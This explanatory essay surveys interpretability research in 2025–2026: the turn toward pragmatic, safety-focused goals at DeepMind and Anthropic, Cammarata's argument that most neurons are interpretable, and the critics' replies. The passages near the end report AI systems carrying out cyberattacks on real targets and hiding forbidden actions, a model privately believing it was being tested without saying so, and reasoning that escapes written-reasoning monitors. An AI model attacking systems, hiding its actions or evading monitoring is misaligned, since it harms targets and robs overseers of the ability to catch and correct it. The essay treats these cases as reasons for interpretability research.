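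*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the move by DeepMind's interpretability team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems whose solution would directly help the development of artificial general intelligence go well, and measures its progress by empirical feedback. By this standard, the multiplication repair is a success because it raised the score, regardless of how much of the model remains unexplained.

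A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Counterfactual reflection training partly supports this objection, because it came out of basic research into how a model holds its intermediate thoughts. A team looking only for better training methods might never have tried it.

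Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in October 2026 that the ambitious programme had been abandoned too early. Many researchers had stopped studying individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata calls this a misreading of the evidence. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata traced this to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the essay. In a language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" grew during training to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself".

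In an essay based on preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By comparison, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable in 2023, by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

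Later studies support parts of this view. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored, report that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the same word, "John", in two otherwise unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

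Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's, because a researcher can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

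The neurons for naked singles in the small Sudoku transformer are very easy to describe, but they account for only the simplest of its steps. A list of what each neuron does also leaves out the attention heads, which select the clue or cell that the model uses next. If Cammarata is right, though, the missing steps should be easier to find, because researchers could trace a computation through the model's own neurons without training a replacement model that introduces its own errors.

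The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but returns to the field's original purpose, which was to explain and anticipate what models do in unexpected situations. This is a demanding standard for neuron descriptions, because one that predicts when a neuron fires on ordinary text may fail on a puzzle with invented rules. Developers would most like predictions for inputs of this kind.

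In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also announced a change of direction. Its main aim had been to fully understand how neural networks work, but it now concentrates on research that should benefit AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

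Tools that translate activations into text can help answer such questions without revealing a complete mechanism. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and confirmed these findings with other methods. Investigators can learn what a model believed this way without knowing the procedure that produced the belief. But a developer needs to know a repaired puzzle solver's procedure to tell whether it will still work on grids twice the size, unless testing every size is practical.

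Lindsey's other reason for the change affects puzzle solving directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their puzzle solving in their layers and less in text, developers will less often be able to find the faulty step by reading. They would then have to look for it in the activations, or go back to making broad changes and testing the results.
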